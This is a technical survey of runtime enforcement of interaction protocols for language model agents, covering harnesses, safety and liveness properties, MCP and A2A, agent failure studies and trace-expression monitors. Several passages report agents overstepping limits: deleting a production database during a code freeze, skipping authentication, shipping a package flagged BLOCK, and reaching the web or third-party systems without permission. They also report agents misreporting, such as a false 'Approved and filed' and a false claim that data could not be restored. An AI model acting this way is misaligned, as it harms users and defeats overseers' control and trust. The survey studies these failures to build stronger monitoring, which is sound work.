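# Runtime enforcement of interaction protocols for language model agents

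## Interaction protocols and what it means to enforce one at run time

An interaction protocol specifies which messages and tool calls may occur in a system, in what order and by which participant. Similar protocols govern internet traffic. Interaction protocols became a practical concern for language model agents, programs in which a large language model chooses the next action, once these agents began to query databases, write to one another and move money. A company may let a model write its letters but require a person to approve each refund before it is paid. Runtime enforcement applies such a rule while the system runs, by preventing or changing any action that would break it.

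### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. The program around it turns that text into action, and *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) calls this program the harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the harness works in Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The harness assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request, with named arguments, for a program to perform an action. In Bolin's example, the model requests the tool `shell` with the command `cat README.md`. The harness runs the command, appends the request and its output to the prompt, and queries the model again. The model can make hundreds of tool calls before it produces a message for the user.

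The model never accesses the file system or the bank account directly. Ordinary code handles each request before it has any effect, and can reject it. The model also depends on its prompt for a record of what has happened so far. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, and a fact such as "the supervisor approved 40 euros" is lost unless that list includes it.

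Frameworks such as Microsoft's AutoGen, CrewAI and LangGraph connect several of these loops. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems in which each agent has a role, a set of abilities and its own tools, and an architecture determines how the agents collaborate, sometimes as equals and sometimes under a leader. One agent's output enters another agent's prompt. Much of this traffic is natural language, and *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) points out that this brings back the ambiguity that formal agent languages were designed to avoid. For example, "The refund looks fine to me" may or may not be an approval, and whether it is treated as one depends on how the receiving model interprets it.

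### A refund rule as a state machine

In a refund system, an identity service checks the customer, a customer-service agent proposes a refund, a supervisor approves it, and a payment tool moves the money. The easiest way to impose this order is to add a sentence to the agent's prompt: "Never issue a refund until the customer's identity is confirmed and a supervisor has approved the amount." Models often follow such instructions, but they also take in everything the customer types, and a customer can type that the supervisor has already agreed. Minor variations in a prompt can also produce entirely different outputs, as Sander and colleagues note.

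The same rule can live outside the model, as a small state machine:

| Protocol state | Event allowed next | New state |
|---|---|---|
| Start | identity service confirms the customer | Identified |
| Identified | agent proposes a refund | Proposed |
| Proposed | supervisor approves | Approved |
| Proposed | supervisor refuses | Closed |
| Approved | agent requests the payment | Closed |

An event is one observed step, such as a message sent, a tool call requested or a tool call completed. A trace is the finite sequence of events so far in a run. The protocol state summarises the trace with just enough information to determine which events may come next. A monitor is a program that reads the trace and checks whether it conforms to the protocol.

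The trace "confirm, propose, approve, request payment" is legal because each event has a row in the table, and the machine passes through Identified, Proposed and Approved to Closed. Without the approval, the monitor rejects the trace at its third event, the payment request, because the state is still Proposed, which permits only the supervisor's approval or refusal. The monitor would also reject a second payment request after the first, since Closed permits no events. The customer's messages don't affect these decisions, provided that the approval event comes from the supervisor's own interface and never from the model's account of what the supervisor wrote.

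*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) calls machines of this kind security automata and defines them by a set of states, a set of initial states, a set of input symbols and a transition function. Each step the monitored program is about to take becomes an input symbol. If the automaton has a transition for that symbol, the program takes the step and the automaton changes state. Otherwise, the mechanism terminates the program.

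The events in the table don't include amounts, so a supervisor who approves 40 euros also permits a payment of 400. For state sets too large to draw, Schneider stores the state in variables and gives each transition a guard, a condition on those variables and the incoming event. Here the monitor would save the customer and the amount at approval and allow a payment only if both match. The systems in later sections differ more in how easily their protocol languages can express such conditions on data than in how they treat the order of events.

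### What a gate can and cannot guarantee

The table forbids certain steps but doesn't require anyone to take a step. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the standard formal definition of this difference. They model a run as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of runs. If a run stops, its last state repeats forever.

A safety property requires that something bad never happens. Formally, *P* is a safety property if every run outside *P* has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into *P*. "No payment before approval" is a safety property because the breach happens at an identifiable moment and nothing later undoes it. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Formally, *P* is a liveness property if every finite beginning has at least one continuation that lies in *P*. "Every approved refund is eventually paid"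 is a liveness property, and no finite trace can show it broken, because a customer who has waited a year may still receive the money tomorrow.

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Let *P* contain the runs that respect the table and pay every approved refund. The safety part is the smallest safety property that contains *P*. It admits every run that respects the table, including those that stall forever after approval, because any finite prefix of a stalled run could still continue to a payment. The liveness part excludes exactly the stalled runs.

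Suppose the company puts a monitor in front of the payment tool that receives each requested call and either allows or blocks it. Schneider showed that a mechanism which only observes execution steps and halts the program can enforce only safety properties. The mechanism cannot see the future, so it has to stop a trace that is unacceptable now even if a later event would make it acceptable, because the run might end before that event. It also has to reject a trace after finitely many steps. A safety property is a rule whose violations can all be detected after finitely many steps and cannot be repaired by later events. In Schneider's example, which is close to the refund case, an automaton can prevent a merchant from doing anything except serve a customer who has paid, but it cannot prevent the merchant from doing nothing.

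Blocking additional calls never violates a safety property, so a gate that refuses every call has zero violations. Evaluations of enforcement therefore need to report task completion rates alongside violation counts.

Deadlines are hard to enforce by halting the agent. "The company pays within 24 hours of approval" is a safety property, since the breach is visible when the 24 hours run out, but time keeps passing after the agent is halted. Schneider observed that a limit is enforceable if it counts execution steps but not if it counts seconds. Even a step limit is enforced by stopping the run before the limit passes, which leaves the customer unpaid.

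When a gate rejects a language model agent's call, it usually returns an error message and lets the model try another step instead of terminating the run. The model may recover, or it may repeat the rejected call until a retry limit ends the run. Schneider considered this variant of termination and concluded that adding notification does not change which policies can be enforced. A monitor that can insert its own actions can enforce some properties beyond safety. For example, it could request the payment itself as soon as the approval arrives. The guarantee then depends on the monitor and the payment service, and the language model no longer controls that step.

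### Four points of intervention

Runtime verification checks a running system's trace against a formal specification. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, argues that it suits language models because it treats the model as opaque and supervises only its output. A monitor that only reports a breach is doing verification; to enforce the specification, it must also prevent or change the action. A monitor can prevent a bad call at three points in the agent loop, and at a fourth it can only detect the call when it is too late to prevent it.

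The harness can withhold a tool before the model generates anything. For example, it can keep the payment tool off the list in the prompt until the protocol state is Approved. *Concordat* (2026), which presents a system built on session types, describes this state-based restriction as a coarse form of the constraint on generation that a protocol implies, with the advantage that it works with any model provider. It is coarse because it limits which tools the model may use but not their arguments. It can also require more computation, because providers reuse earlier computation only where a new prompt begins exactly as the old one did, and Bolin lists changing tools mid-conversation among the things that prevent this reuse. The computation needed to sample the model over a conversation grows linearly with reuse and quadratically without it.

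During generation, a program can constrain what the model writes. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing from a probability distribution, and a program with access to that distribution can exclude every token that would lead to a forbidden call. In principle, the program can also constrain the call's arguments, so that the model can write only the approved amount. This method requires control over decoding, which companies that serve models over the internet mostly offer in limited forms, such as a fixed output schema.

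After the model produces a call, the harness can reject it before execution. *Agenra* (2026) describes an authorization system that works at this point. A Python program forwards each proposed call to a core written in Lean, a programming language that supports machine-checked proofs, and the core compares the call with the state of the task. The core also marks the supervisor's approval as used before the tool runs, so that one approval cannot authorize two payments. The system checks that an approval exists but cannot assess whether the supervisor judged well.

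A monitor can still detect a violation after execution. This is too late to prevent a refund, but the company can alert someone, attempt a reversal or stop the next payment. If no gate controls an event, such as a message from an outside party, the monitor may only be able to detect the violation.

A guarantee depends mostly on rejecting disallowed actions before they execute. A model can name a tool that the harness has withheld, so the harness still needs to check each call. That check is reliable only if every route to the effect passes through it, a requirement security engineers call complete mediation. Schneider warned that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them deep inside it. An agent with a shell tool and the payment service's credentials could bypass a check on the payment tool with one command. Basin and colleagues (2012) later refined Schneider's formal conditions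 for prevention, which are covered later with the monitors that depend on them.

### What MCP and A2A standardise

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to other agents, are widely adopted protocols, but neither would stop the unapproved refund. Sander and colleagues define a protocol in computing as rules for the format, sequence and meaning of messages. MCP and A2A deal mainly with format. The sequence rules they do have govern the exchange itself and are the same for a refund as for a weather forecast.

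Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) defines how a client requests a server's list of tools, how each tool describes its arguments, and how calls and results are formatted. It describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and invoke them on its own. It recommends, but does not require, that a human be able to deny a call. The tool list may depend on the credentials sent with a request, but it must not change as a side effect of earlier requests on the same connection. An MCP server therefore cannot hide the payment tool until an approval arrives over that connection, so the harness has to withhold any tools that the protocol state does not allow.

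The July 2026 version also removed sessions. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement, each request is now independent, and a server that needs to link two calls issues an identifier for the model to pass back. A server can pause a call to ask for confirmation; the Model Context Protocol post on the release candidate gives the example "Delete 3 files?". A supervisor can give approval this way, but MCP does not require that approval before payment. The owner of the payment server can program this requirement, but it is then private code in one server, which the identity service and the supervisor cannot see.

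A2A comes closer to a state machine. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, lists its four objects: an agent card that advertises what an agent can do, a task, a message, and an artifact that the task produces. A task is in one of nine states, including submitted, working, input required and completed. Illegal transitions raise named errors, for example when a client tries to cancel a finished task. These states describe the progress of any kind of job. A refund task can therefore go from submitted through working to completed whether or not the supervisor is involved, and the client cannot see the steps in between because A2A treats the remote agent as opaque.

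### Protocol languages older than language models

Researchers in multi-agent systems faced the question of how to order messages long before language models. The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language of the early 1990s gave software agents a shared set of message types, such as "ask" and "tell". Its successor, the FIPA Agent Communication Language, gave each message a formal structure with sender, receiver and content. Other formalisms, some from the theory of programming languages, specify how a whole conversation may proceed. Three families of these formalisms recur in current work on language model agents.

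A trace expression combines events with operators such as sequence, choice and interleaving to denote a set of allowed traces. Session types describe the protocol of a communication channel as a type; *Concordat* gives the example "send an integer, receive a boolean, end". Multiparty session types derive each participant's local protocol from one global protocol, a step known as projection, and a runtime monitor can enforce the local protocol on an untrusted participant. Language model agents need this runtime check because no compiler can check in advance what a model will send. A commitment is a debtor's obligation to a creditor to bring about one condition if another holds. For example, once the supervisor approves, the company owes the customer the refund. A gate cannot make the company pay, but a monitor that tracks commitments can record that the refund is owed and who owes it.

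## Failures of order and coordination in agent frameworks

Agent frameworks make it easy to connect several language models but mostly leave the order of work to prompts. LangGraph lets a developer lay out a workflow as a graph with cycles, retries and pauses for a human, and AutoGen supplies patterns for conversations between agents. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, 2026) observes that such frameworks typically don't enforce that a run ends or that each agent keeps to its role. Studies of failed runs give a rough idea of how often this matters and how many failures an enforced protocol could prevent.

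### The MAST taxonomy

Much of this work builds on the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley published in 2025. They read about 150 traces without preset categories and identified 14 failure modes. To test the definitions, three annotators independently labelled 15 traces, reaching a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement. A language model then labelled more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks. These included AG2, which grew out of AutoGen, as well as MetaGPT and ChatDev, whose agents play the staff of a software company. They did not include LangGraph or CrewAI.

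System design issues, where agents ignore the task description, repeat steps or fail to stop when they should, make up 44.2% of the labelled failures. Inter-agent misalignment accounts for 32.3% and includes agents that drift off the task or act against their own stated reasoning. The remaining 23.5% are failures of task verification, where a run ends too early or the result isn't checked properly. One run can contain several failures, so these percentages are shares of failures, not of runs.

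A common failure mode may do little harm. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies MAST to a newer set of traces and reports step repetition in 71% of the successful runs of Google's Gemini 3 Flash and 59% of the failed ones. An agent can have good reason to repeat a query, and a rule against all repetition would stop many runs that were going to succeed.

### Newer models and other kinds of evidence

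The models behind MAST's figures are now old, but newer ones still act out of order. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in three current harnesses: Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Each agent worked for a different person or organisation, held its own files and credentials, and could reach the other agents only through a message relay.

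Lead agents routinely filed the finished work before their peers had replied, and did so more often in larger teams. Some teams kept exchanging inquiries and never submitted anything. Agents acted on expired approvals, and one reported "Approved and filed" although its lead found no approval record. In a software-release scenario, a security agent answered BLOCK to a malicious package, but the release engineer shipped it anyway. BLOCK was an ordinary message and could not stop the release. In the refund system, the equivalent would be a payment going through after the supervisor had refused it.

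Shekkizhar and colleagues make claims about which failures occur, not how often, so their study cannot be used to update MAST's percentages. It does provide evidence for enforcement. No agent in any run refetched a document to check another agent's factual claim. Checks of this kind happened only where the system forced them, for example through a gate that compared two numerical results and blocked progress when they differed. Replacing the A2A connection with a direct relay did not systematically change outcomes, which is unsurprising because A2A does not specify the business procedure.

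Endless loops can also come from the developer's code. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) presents a scanner that looks for loops without a dependable exit. It reported 74 suspected loops in 6,549 agent projects, and 68 turned out to be real. LangGraph and AutoGen projects contained 45 of the 68. Developers using either framework create loops through calls such as `add_conditional_edges`, so searching for an ordinary loop statement won't find them. In one confirmed case, a planner queries the model until its output can be parsed, so the program never stops if parsing always fails. The 68 loops affect 47 projects, fewer than 1% of those scanned, though the scanner can only find the patterns it models.

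The failures found in bug reports differ from those found in traces. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) extracted 1,196 failures from issues and pull requests in 229 GitHub repositories, mostly from before mid-2025. The most common type, at 26.3%, was a failure in an external tool or API when the agent's request may have been valid. The next, at 14.9%, was the agent misusing a tool. By their mapping, 63% of the failures belong to types that MAST lacks. Developers are more likely to file a bug report about a crash than about a poor plan, so the GitHub data probably overstate the share of technical faults, while MAST, which starts from agents' conversations, probably understates it.

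### A failed handoff between three agents

*An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) shows a coordination failure at the level of single events. The tested system comes from a tutorial for Google's Agent Development Kit. A Weather agent answers weather questions and hands greetings and farewells to two other agents, each of which should do its one job and return control.

The experiment used Oroboro, a Python package for temporal assertions, which are statements about the order of events that a monitor checks during the run. Each tool call counted as one event, and a transfer of control was itself a tool call. One assertion reads:

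`xferToGreeting >> sayHello + xferToWeather`

The sign `>>` means that if the event on its left occurs, the events on its right must come next, and `+` joins consecutive events. A transfer to the Greeting agent must therefore be followed immediately by a call to the greeting tool, and then by a transfer back to the Weather agent. The monitor checks only tool calls, so the wording of the agents' replies doesn't affect the result.

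With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in all three agents, ten runs of a short script satisfied every assertion. When a small version of Llama 3.2 running on a laptop replaced it in the Greeting and Farewell agents, three of ten runs violated an assertion. In a typical failure, the Greeting agent said hello and then transferred control to itself. It told the user that it had no access to current weather, although the Weather agent did. The monitor reported one violation because the third event was not the expected transfer back, and another because the second transfer to the Greeting agent produced no greeting.

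Three failures are too few to establish how much the smaller model contributed. If both set-ups failed equally often, all three would still occur in the small-model runs about one time in ten. The experiment shows that a model can fail a two-step procedure and that a one-line rule can detect the failure. Oroboro only reported the violations. A gate could have rejected the transfer to the wrong agent, but the small model might then have requested it again, so it would be more dependable for the harness itself to make the transfer back.

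### Broken rules in successful runs

An agent can skip a required step and still reach the correct result, and most benchmarks will count the run as a success. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (*Willful Disobedience*, 2026) looked for such cases in 424 traces from τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The benchmark scores the final state of the company's database and what the agent tells the customer. Their tool, AgentPex, uses a language model to extract explicit rules from an agent's system prompt and then judge whether a trace obeys them.

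Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned a perfect score in 58 runs, but AgentPex found at least one procedural violation in 48 of them (83%). Most of Claude's violations were minor. The prompt told the agent not to write to the customer and call a tool in the same message, and Claude did so in 128 of its 140 traces. Breaches of this rule make up 449 of the 723 recorded violations. They seldom harm anyone, and a harness can prevent them with a few lines of code. The 83% figure is therefore a poor measure of how often agents skip steps that matter.

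OpenAI's o4-mini scored highest of the three models on rules about the order of steps, with 80.6 out of 100 against 63.7 for GPT-4.1 and 59.2 for Claude, but it broke a more serious rule. It was the only one to skip authentication, changing a customer's account in seven instances without first checking who the customer was. An average compliance score can hide the violation that a company most wants to prevent. A state machine like the one for refunds would have blocked all seven changes, because none of these customers would have reached the Identified state.

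These results depend on a model's judgement both to extract the rules and to apply them. Human annotators checked 13 of the violations AgentPex flagged in the telephone company's traces and found no false alarms, but that is a small sample. AgentPex also penalises departures from a plan that a model predicted, and that plan can include steps the company never required. All three models are now old, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

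### Two incidents outside the benchmarks

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, an online programming service. He reported on X that the agent had deleted his production database during a code freeze, although he had told it not to make changes without his permission. The agent also told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate development databases from production databases.

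Lemkin's freeze existed only as text in the conversation. A protocol could have represented it as a state that blocks all writes to the production database until Lemkin lifts the freeze through his own interface. This rule depends on complete mediation, meaning that every command must be checked, whereas Masad's remedy removes the agent's route to the production database altogether. Neither measure would have stopped the false statement about recovery, which broke no rule about the order of actions.

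Complete mediation also matters in a later case. Shekkizhar and colleagues describe agents that entered third-party systems without authorisation while pursuing their tasks, citing OpenAI's 2026 account of an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Their own experiments produced milder versions, in which some agents without permission to browse the web reached it through the model provider's search service. A protocol that covers only the agent's listed tools can't block a route that its designers didn't know existed.

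### Which failures a protocol could stop

Enforcement works best where the failure is a missing or misplaced event. If an agent skips a prerequisite, such as authentication or a customer's confirmation, the monitor rejects the later step until the earlier one has occurred. It can also reject a handoff to the wrong agent. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) classifies missed endings, premature endings and loops as control-flow failures, separate from failures of reasoning. A protocol can address all three control-flow failures.

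A trace also shows when an agent messages the wrong recipient. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and waited for 81 turns until the run ended. A protocol that ties each role to a fixed account would have rejected the message, and a limit on waiting would have ended the run sooner.

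Loops are harder to handle because "the run eventually ends" is a liveness property. A monitor has to enforce a limit instead, such as at most five attempts at the same call. Paduraru and colleagues propose a more flexible test that adds up the unresolved subtasks, pending approvals and active retries, and raises an alarm if the total doesn't fall over a set number of steps. However, an agent that keeps checking on a slow supervisor would also set off the alarm. A limit may end a deadlock, in which the agents all wait for one another, but it leaves the task unfinished.

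The monitor can prevent a premature ending by refusing a final answer until the required steps have occurred. It can also check where the answer came from. Wang and colleagues found that the model provider's content filter had crashed the coordinating agent in 26 of 58 runs of Magentic-One, a team of agents from Microsoft. In 25 of those 26 runs, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. A protocol that accepts the answer only from a named role would have exposed this.

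MAST's shares give a rough estimate of the split. The judgements in the last column are an interpretation and assume that someone has written a suitable protocol for the task.

| MAST failure mode | Share of failures | Could a protocol stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Step repetition | 15.7% | Yes, with a limit |
| Unaware of termination conditions | 12.4% | Yes, with a limit or a defined end |
| Premature termination | 6.2% | Yes |
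| Conversation reset | 2.2% | Yes |
| Disobeying the role description | 1.5% | Yes, where the role restricts actions |
| No or incomplete verification | 8.2% | Partly: it can require a check but not a thorough one |
| Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.2% | No |
| Disobeying the task description | 11.8% | Mostly no |
| Incorrect verification | 9.1% | No |
| Task derailment | 7.4% | Mostly no |
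| Failing to ask for clarification | 6.8% | Mostly no |
| Lost history, ignored input or withheld information | 5.6% | Mostly no |

The modes marked "yes" add up to 38%, or 46% with missing verification. These figures are upper limits, because repeated steps and missed endings make up almost three quarters of the 38%, and capping them saves money but doesn't complete the task. Without repeated steps, which are also common in successful runs, the 38% drops to 22%.

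Wang and colleagues had Claude read 95 failed runs in full and judge which controls would have addressed each failure. Claude judged that a stall or termination rule would have addressed 40% of the runs, a runtime policy 32%, and a coordination protocol 19%, with some runs counted in more than one group. When Claude named the most direct control for each run, it chose one of these three in 21 runs (22%). It judged that an independent judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored would have addressed 74% of the runs.

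Nobody reran the failed tasks with the controls in place, and no human checked a sample of Claude's judgements. The choice of tasks also makes protocols look less useful. Nearly all the runs were question-answering tasks, and in 92 of the 95 no agent touched a shared or outside system, so the sample contains almost none of the unapproved payments and deletions that companies would want a gate to block. For agents that move money, a protocol could prevent a much larger share of the harm than of the failures.

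Enforcing the order of steps does not prevent failures of content or judgement. An approval can arrive in the right order but rest on a false claim, and an agent can follow every step of a refund procedure for a customer who wanted an exchange. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined 3,211 failed debates among agents that ran on open-weight models. In 94.9% of them, the agents failed to recover from an error, often after another agent had supplied a correction or the right answer. The agents agreed too early in 71% of failed debates, compared with 20% of successful ones. A protocol could require a round of objections before the vote, but it cannot ensure that agents weigh those objections properly.

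Pitre and colleagues also compared set-ups on the same questions. Placing the agents in a hierarchy made them switch back and forth between answers less often but did not reduce the overall failure rate. Letting them retrieve documents cut failures from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require combining several facts.

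## Trace expressions, from agent monitors to chatbots

Skipped approvals, wrong handoffs and repeated calls can all be detected from the order of events. A trace expression is a formula that specifies the allowed orders of events. A monitor rewrites the formula after every event to describe what may still happen, so the formula also serves as the protocol state. In *An Unexpected Journey*, Ferrando (2019) traces the formalism to work that began in 2012. He and his colleagues at the University of Genoa have used it mainly to monitor conversations between software agents.

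### Operators and transitions

Trace expressions refer to events through event types, each of which stands for a set of events. The type `approve`, for example, could match an approval from any supervisor. Ancona, Ferrando and colleagues, in *Agent Interaction Protocols*, give the following operators, where θ is an event type and τ, τ1 and τ2 are trace expressions:

- `ε` (empty trace) denotes the trace in which nothing happens.
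- `θ:τ` (prefix) denotes an event of type θ followed by a trace of τ.
- `τ1·τ2` (concatenation) denotes a trace of τ1 followed by a trace of τ2.
- `τ1∧τ2` (intersection) denotes the traces that belong to both τ1 and τ2.
- `τ1∨τ2` (union) denotes the traces that belong to at least one of them.
- `τ1|τ2` (shuffle, or interleaving) denotes a trace of τ1 merged with a trace of τ2 in any way that keeps the order within each.

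The refund rule fits on one line in this notation. Suppose the company also screens each order for fraud, and the screening may come before or after the identity check:

```
R = (confirm:ε | screen:ε) · propose:(approve:pay:ε ∨ refuse:ε)
```

The transition relation contains the triple (τ, e, τ′) whenever event e can take the protocol from state τ to state τ′. A prefix `θ:τ` becomes τ when the event matches θ. A union moves if either side can move, and drops the other side. In a shuffle, one side moves and the other stays unchanged. An intersection moves only if both sides can move on the same event. A concatenation moves on its left side, but if the left side can already end, the right side can move instead and the left side is dropped. The empty trace has no moves.

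For a legal refund, the monitor rewrites R as follows. Each line shows an event and the expression that remains after it.

```
start      (confirm:ε | screen:ε) · propose:(approve:pay:ε ∨ refuse:ε)
screen     (confirm:ε | ε) · propose:(approve:pay:ε ∨ refuse:ε)
confirm    (ε | ε) · propose:(approve:pay:ε ∨ refuse:ε)
propose    approve:pay:ε ∨ refuse:ε
approve    pay:ε
pay        ε
```

If the agent requests the payment right after its proposal, the monitor's remaining expression is `approve:pay:ε ∨ refuse:ε`. Neither side accepts `pay` as the next event, so the monitor reports a violation. Separate rules determine whether a run may stop. It may stop when the remaining expression is the empty trace `ε`, but not when it is a prefix such as `pay:ε`. A union allows stopping if either side does, and the other operators require both sides to allow it. If a run stops after the approval, `pay:ε`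 remains, so a monitor that receives notice of the ending can report the missing payment.

The shuffle operator saves the most writing. Two checks that can happen in either order need four states in a table, one for each combination of finished and unfinished checks. Ten independent checks would need 1,024 states, while the trace expression just lists the ten events with shuffle signs between them. Intersection lets a company add a rule without rewriting the old one, because each event must be legal under both rules.

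### Recursion and unanswered requests

An expression can refer to itself. Ancona and colleagues give the example `P = buy:(ε ∨ P)`, which allows one or more purchase requests, including an infinite series. A monitor for P would therefore never flag an agent stuck in a loop of these requests.

Two restrictions keep monitoring practical. Every cycle must pass through a prefix, because a definition such as `P = P ∨ P` would make the monitor rewrite the expression forever without consuming an event. The expression should also be deterministic, because if two branches begin with the same event, the monitor may follow one and have to go back and try the other when the next event doesn't fit.

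Recursion combined with concatenation can express protocols that no finite automaton can. Suppose an agent may send any number of requests to other services, each reply must follow some unanswered request, and the run may end only when every request has its reply:

```
D = ε ∨ request:(D · reply:D)

start      D
request    D · reply:D
request    (D · reply:D) · reply:D
reply      D · reply:D
reply      D
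```

Each request adds a pending `reply` to the expression, and each reply removes one. A finite automaton cannot keep an unlimited count. An automaton with 100 states must reach the same state after two different numbers of requests between 0 and 100, say 40 and 70. From then on it treats both runs alike, so if it lets the first run end after 40 replies, it also lets the second end with 30 requests unanswered. Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi (2026), in *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions*, make the same point about stacks, where each item pushed must later be popped. Ferrando, Winikoff and colleagues (2019), in *On the Enactability of Agent Interaction Protocols*, state that trace expressions also go beyond context-free languages, a class that already includes nested brackets.

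For a refund desk, this advantage is modest. A security automaton with a counter variable can enforce the same rule, and so can a finite automaton if the company caps the number of open requests. The expression also grows with every unanswered request. D doesn't check that a reply answers the right request, since it only compares the number of replies with the number of requests.

### Parameters and the Runtime Monitoring Language

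A trace expression needs variables to check that two events belong together. *Agent Interaction Protocols* gives the example of a bookshop where Barbara asks Carol to reserve a book, and Carol should then ask the warehouse whether it is in stock. An expression with plain event types would also accept a stock query from Hillary, who never received the request. Parametric trace expressions rule this out by binding a variable to a value in one event and requiring the same value in a later one.

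The Runtime Monitoring Language (RML) makes these features easier to use. Ancona, Franceschini and colleagues (2021) present it in *RML* as a small language dedicated to runtime verification. A compiler translates RML into a lower-level calculus with deterministic rewriting rules. Franceschini (2020) tested the resulting monitors in *RML* on programs for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser.

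In RML, an event is a set of keys and values, and an event type is a pattern. The event matches if it contains every key in the pattern with a fitting value, and any additional keys make no difference. A refund rule that compares amounts could look like this:

```
approved(c, a) matches {event: 'approve', customer: c, amount: a};
paid(c, a) matches {event: 'pay', customer: c, amount: a};
Main = {let c, a; approved(c, a) paid(c, a)}*;
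```

The keyword `let` introduces the variables, two terms side by side form a sequence, and the star allows any number of repetitions. When the supervisor approves 40 euros for customer 17, the monitor binds `c` to 17 and `a` to 40. A payment of 400 euros to the same customer then doesn't match, though the simple state machine would have accepted it. The star also gives each repetition fresh variables, so the next refund can have a different customer and amount.

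*Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) defines RML's four verdicts by how the trace could continue. "True" and "false" are final, because no later event can change them. "Currently true" means that the trace satisfies the rule so far but a later event could break it. "Currently false" means that the trace does not yet satisfy the rule but some continuation would. The refund rule is currently false after the approval, currently true after the matching payment, and false if the payment is 400 euros instead. A gate should therefore block only on "false", because blocking on "currently false" as well would stop every refund before the payment. Donnelly and colleagues use the verdicts to compute rewards for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical feedback, and not to control language model agents.

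### From Jason and JADE to RV4JaCa

The first monitors in this line of work supervised agents that programmers had written by hand. *Decentralizing MAS Monitoring with DecAMon* (Ferrando, Ancona and Mascardi, 2017) describes how a sniffer, a program that observes messages without disturbing them, becomes a monitor once it can also apply the transition rules. These rules translate almost directly into Prolog, a logic programming language. Jason, a programming language for agents with explicit beliefs and goals, has a reasoning engine similar to Prolog. JADE, a Java platform on which agents exchange messages, connects to a Prolog system through a software bridge.

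*RV4JaCa* (Engelmann, Panisson and colleagues, 2022) brought RML to JaCaMo, which combines Jason agents with a shared environment and an organisation of roles. A sniffer observes all messages between agents. Another component converts each message to JSON and sends it to an RML monitor. If the monitor finds a violation, this component can inform a special agent, which warns the agents concerned. RV4JaCa thus helps a system recover from a violation but does not block the message that caused it.

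The test system helps hospital staff allocate beds. A member of staff talks to it through Dialogflow, Google's chatbot platform, and specialised agents check or improve the plan. One rule stops the person from changing the subject too early. If the assistant returns a validated plan, the person must respond to it, for example by accepting it, declining it or asking for a better one, before raising another topic. The other rule requires every question to receive an answer:

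```
Main = {let ag1, ag2; question(ag1, ag2) answer(ag2, ag1)}*;
```

The variables take their values from the question, so the rule covers any pair of agents, including agents that join later. The answer must be the next message, so when two pairs talk at the same time, a harmless question from one pair counts as a violation if the other pair's question is still unanswered. A system with parallel conversations would need the shuffle operator.

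### RV4Chatbot

*RV4Chatbot* (Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, 2024) applies the approach to conversations between a person and a chatbot. It covers intent-based chatbots, which don't generate their own replies. A classifier assigns each sentence to one of a fixed list of intents, such as "add an object", and extracts parameters such as the position. A decision maker chooses the next action, and an actuator carries it out.

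RV4Chatbot puts a wrapper around the decision maker and checks each turn twice. The wrapper first sends the user's intent and its parameters to the monitor, which catches requests that the protocol does not allow. If the verdict is true or inconclusive, the decision maker chooses an action, and the wrapper sends it to the monitor before the actuator performs it. This second check catches wrong decisions by the chatbot. If either verdict is false, the chatbot returns to its listening state with a message that explains the failure.

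Of the two implementations, only the one for Dialogflow keeps this design in full. Every message passes through a new component, which replaces a forbidden action with an error message. The version for Rasa, an open-source chatbot framework, uses the same protocol and monitor and needs only a file of 150 lines and three lines of configuration. However, Rasa calls the monitor after an action has taken place, so the monitor can only detect violations, not prevent them. Gatti and colleagues accepted this limitation to keep installation simple.

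The test chatbot helps a user lay out a simulated factory floor, and RML monitors check three rules:

- The user may not add an object at a position that is already taken.
- If the user places an object relative to another, as in "Add a robot on the left of Robot3", the other object must already be on the floor.
- The classifier must be more than 60% confident in its reading of each message.

The rule on taken positions shows how RML stores history. After the user adds an object at (3, 5) and the chatbot confirms it, the rest of the conversation must satisfy `not_add_object(x, y)* ∧ AddObject`, with `x` and `y` bound to 3 and 5. The left side forbids another object at that position, and the right side starts the rule again for the next object. As printed, the rule has no case for removal, so the monitor would keep blocking (3, 5) even after the user removed the object.

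Gatti and colleagues measured the monitor's overhead by running a scripted 12-message conversation without a monitor, with a dummy monitor that approves everything, and with the real monitor. They plotted the response times and called the overhead negligible, but gave no figure. The chatbot recognised three intents, and a script replaced the simulated factory. They left tests of larger rule sets, parallel conversations and heavier traffic for future work.

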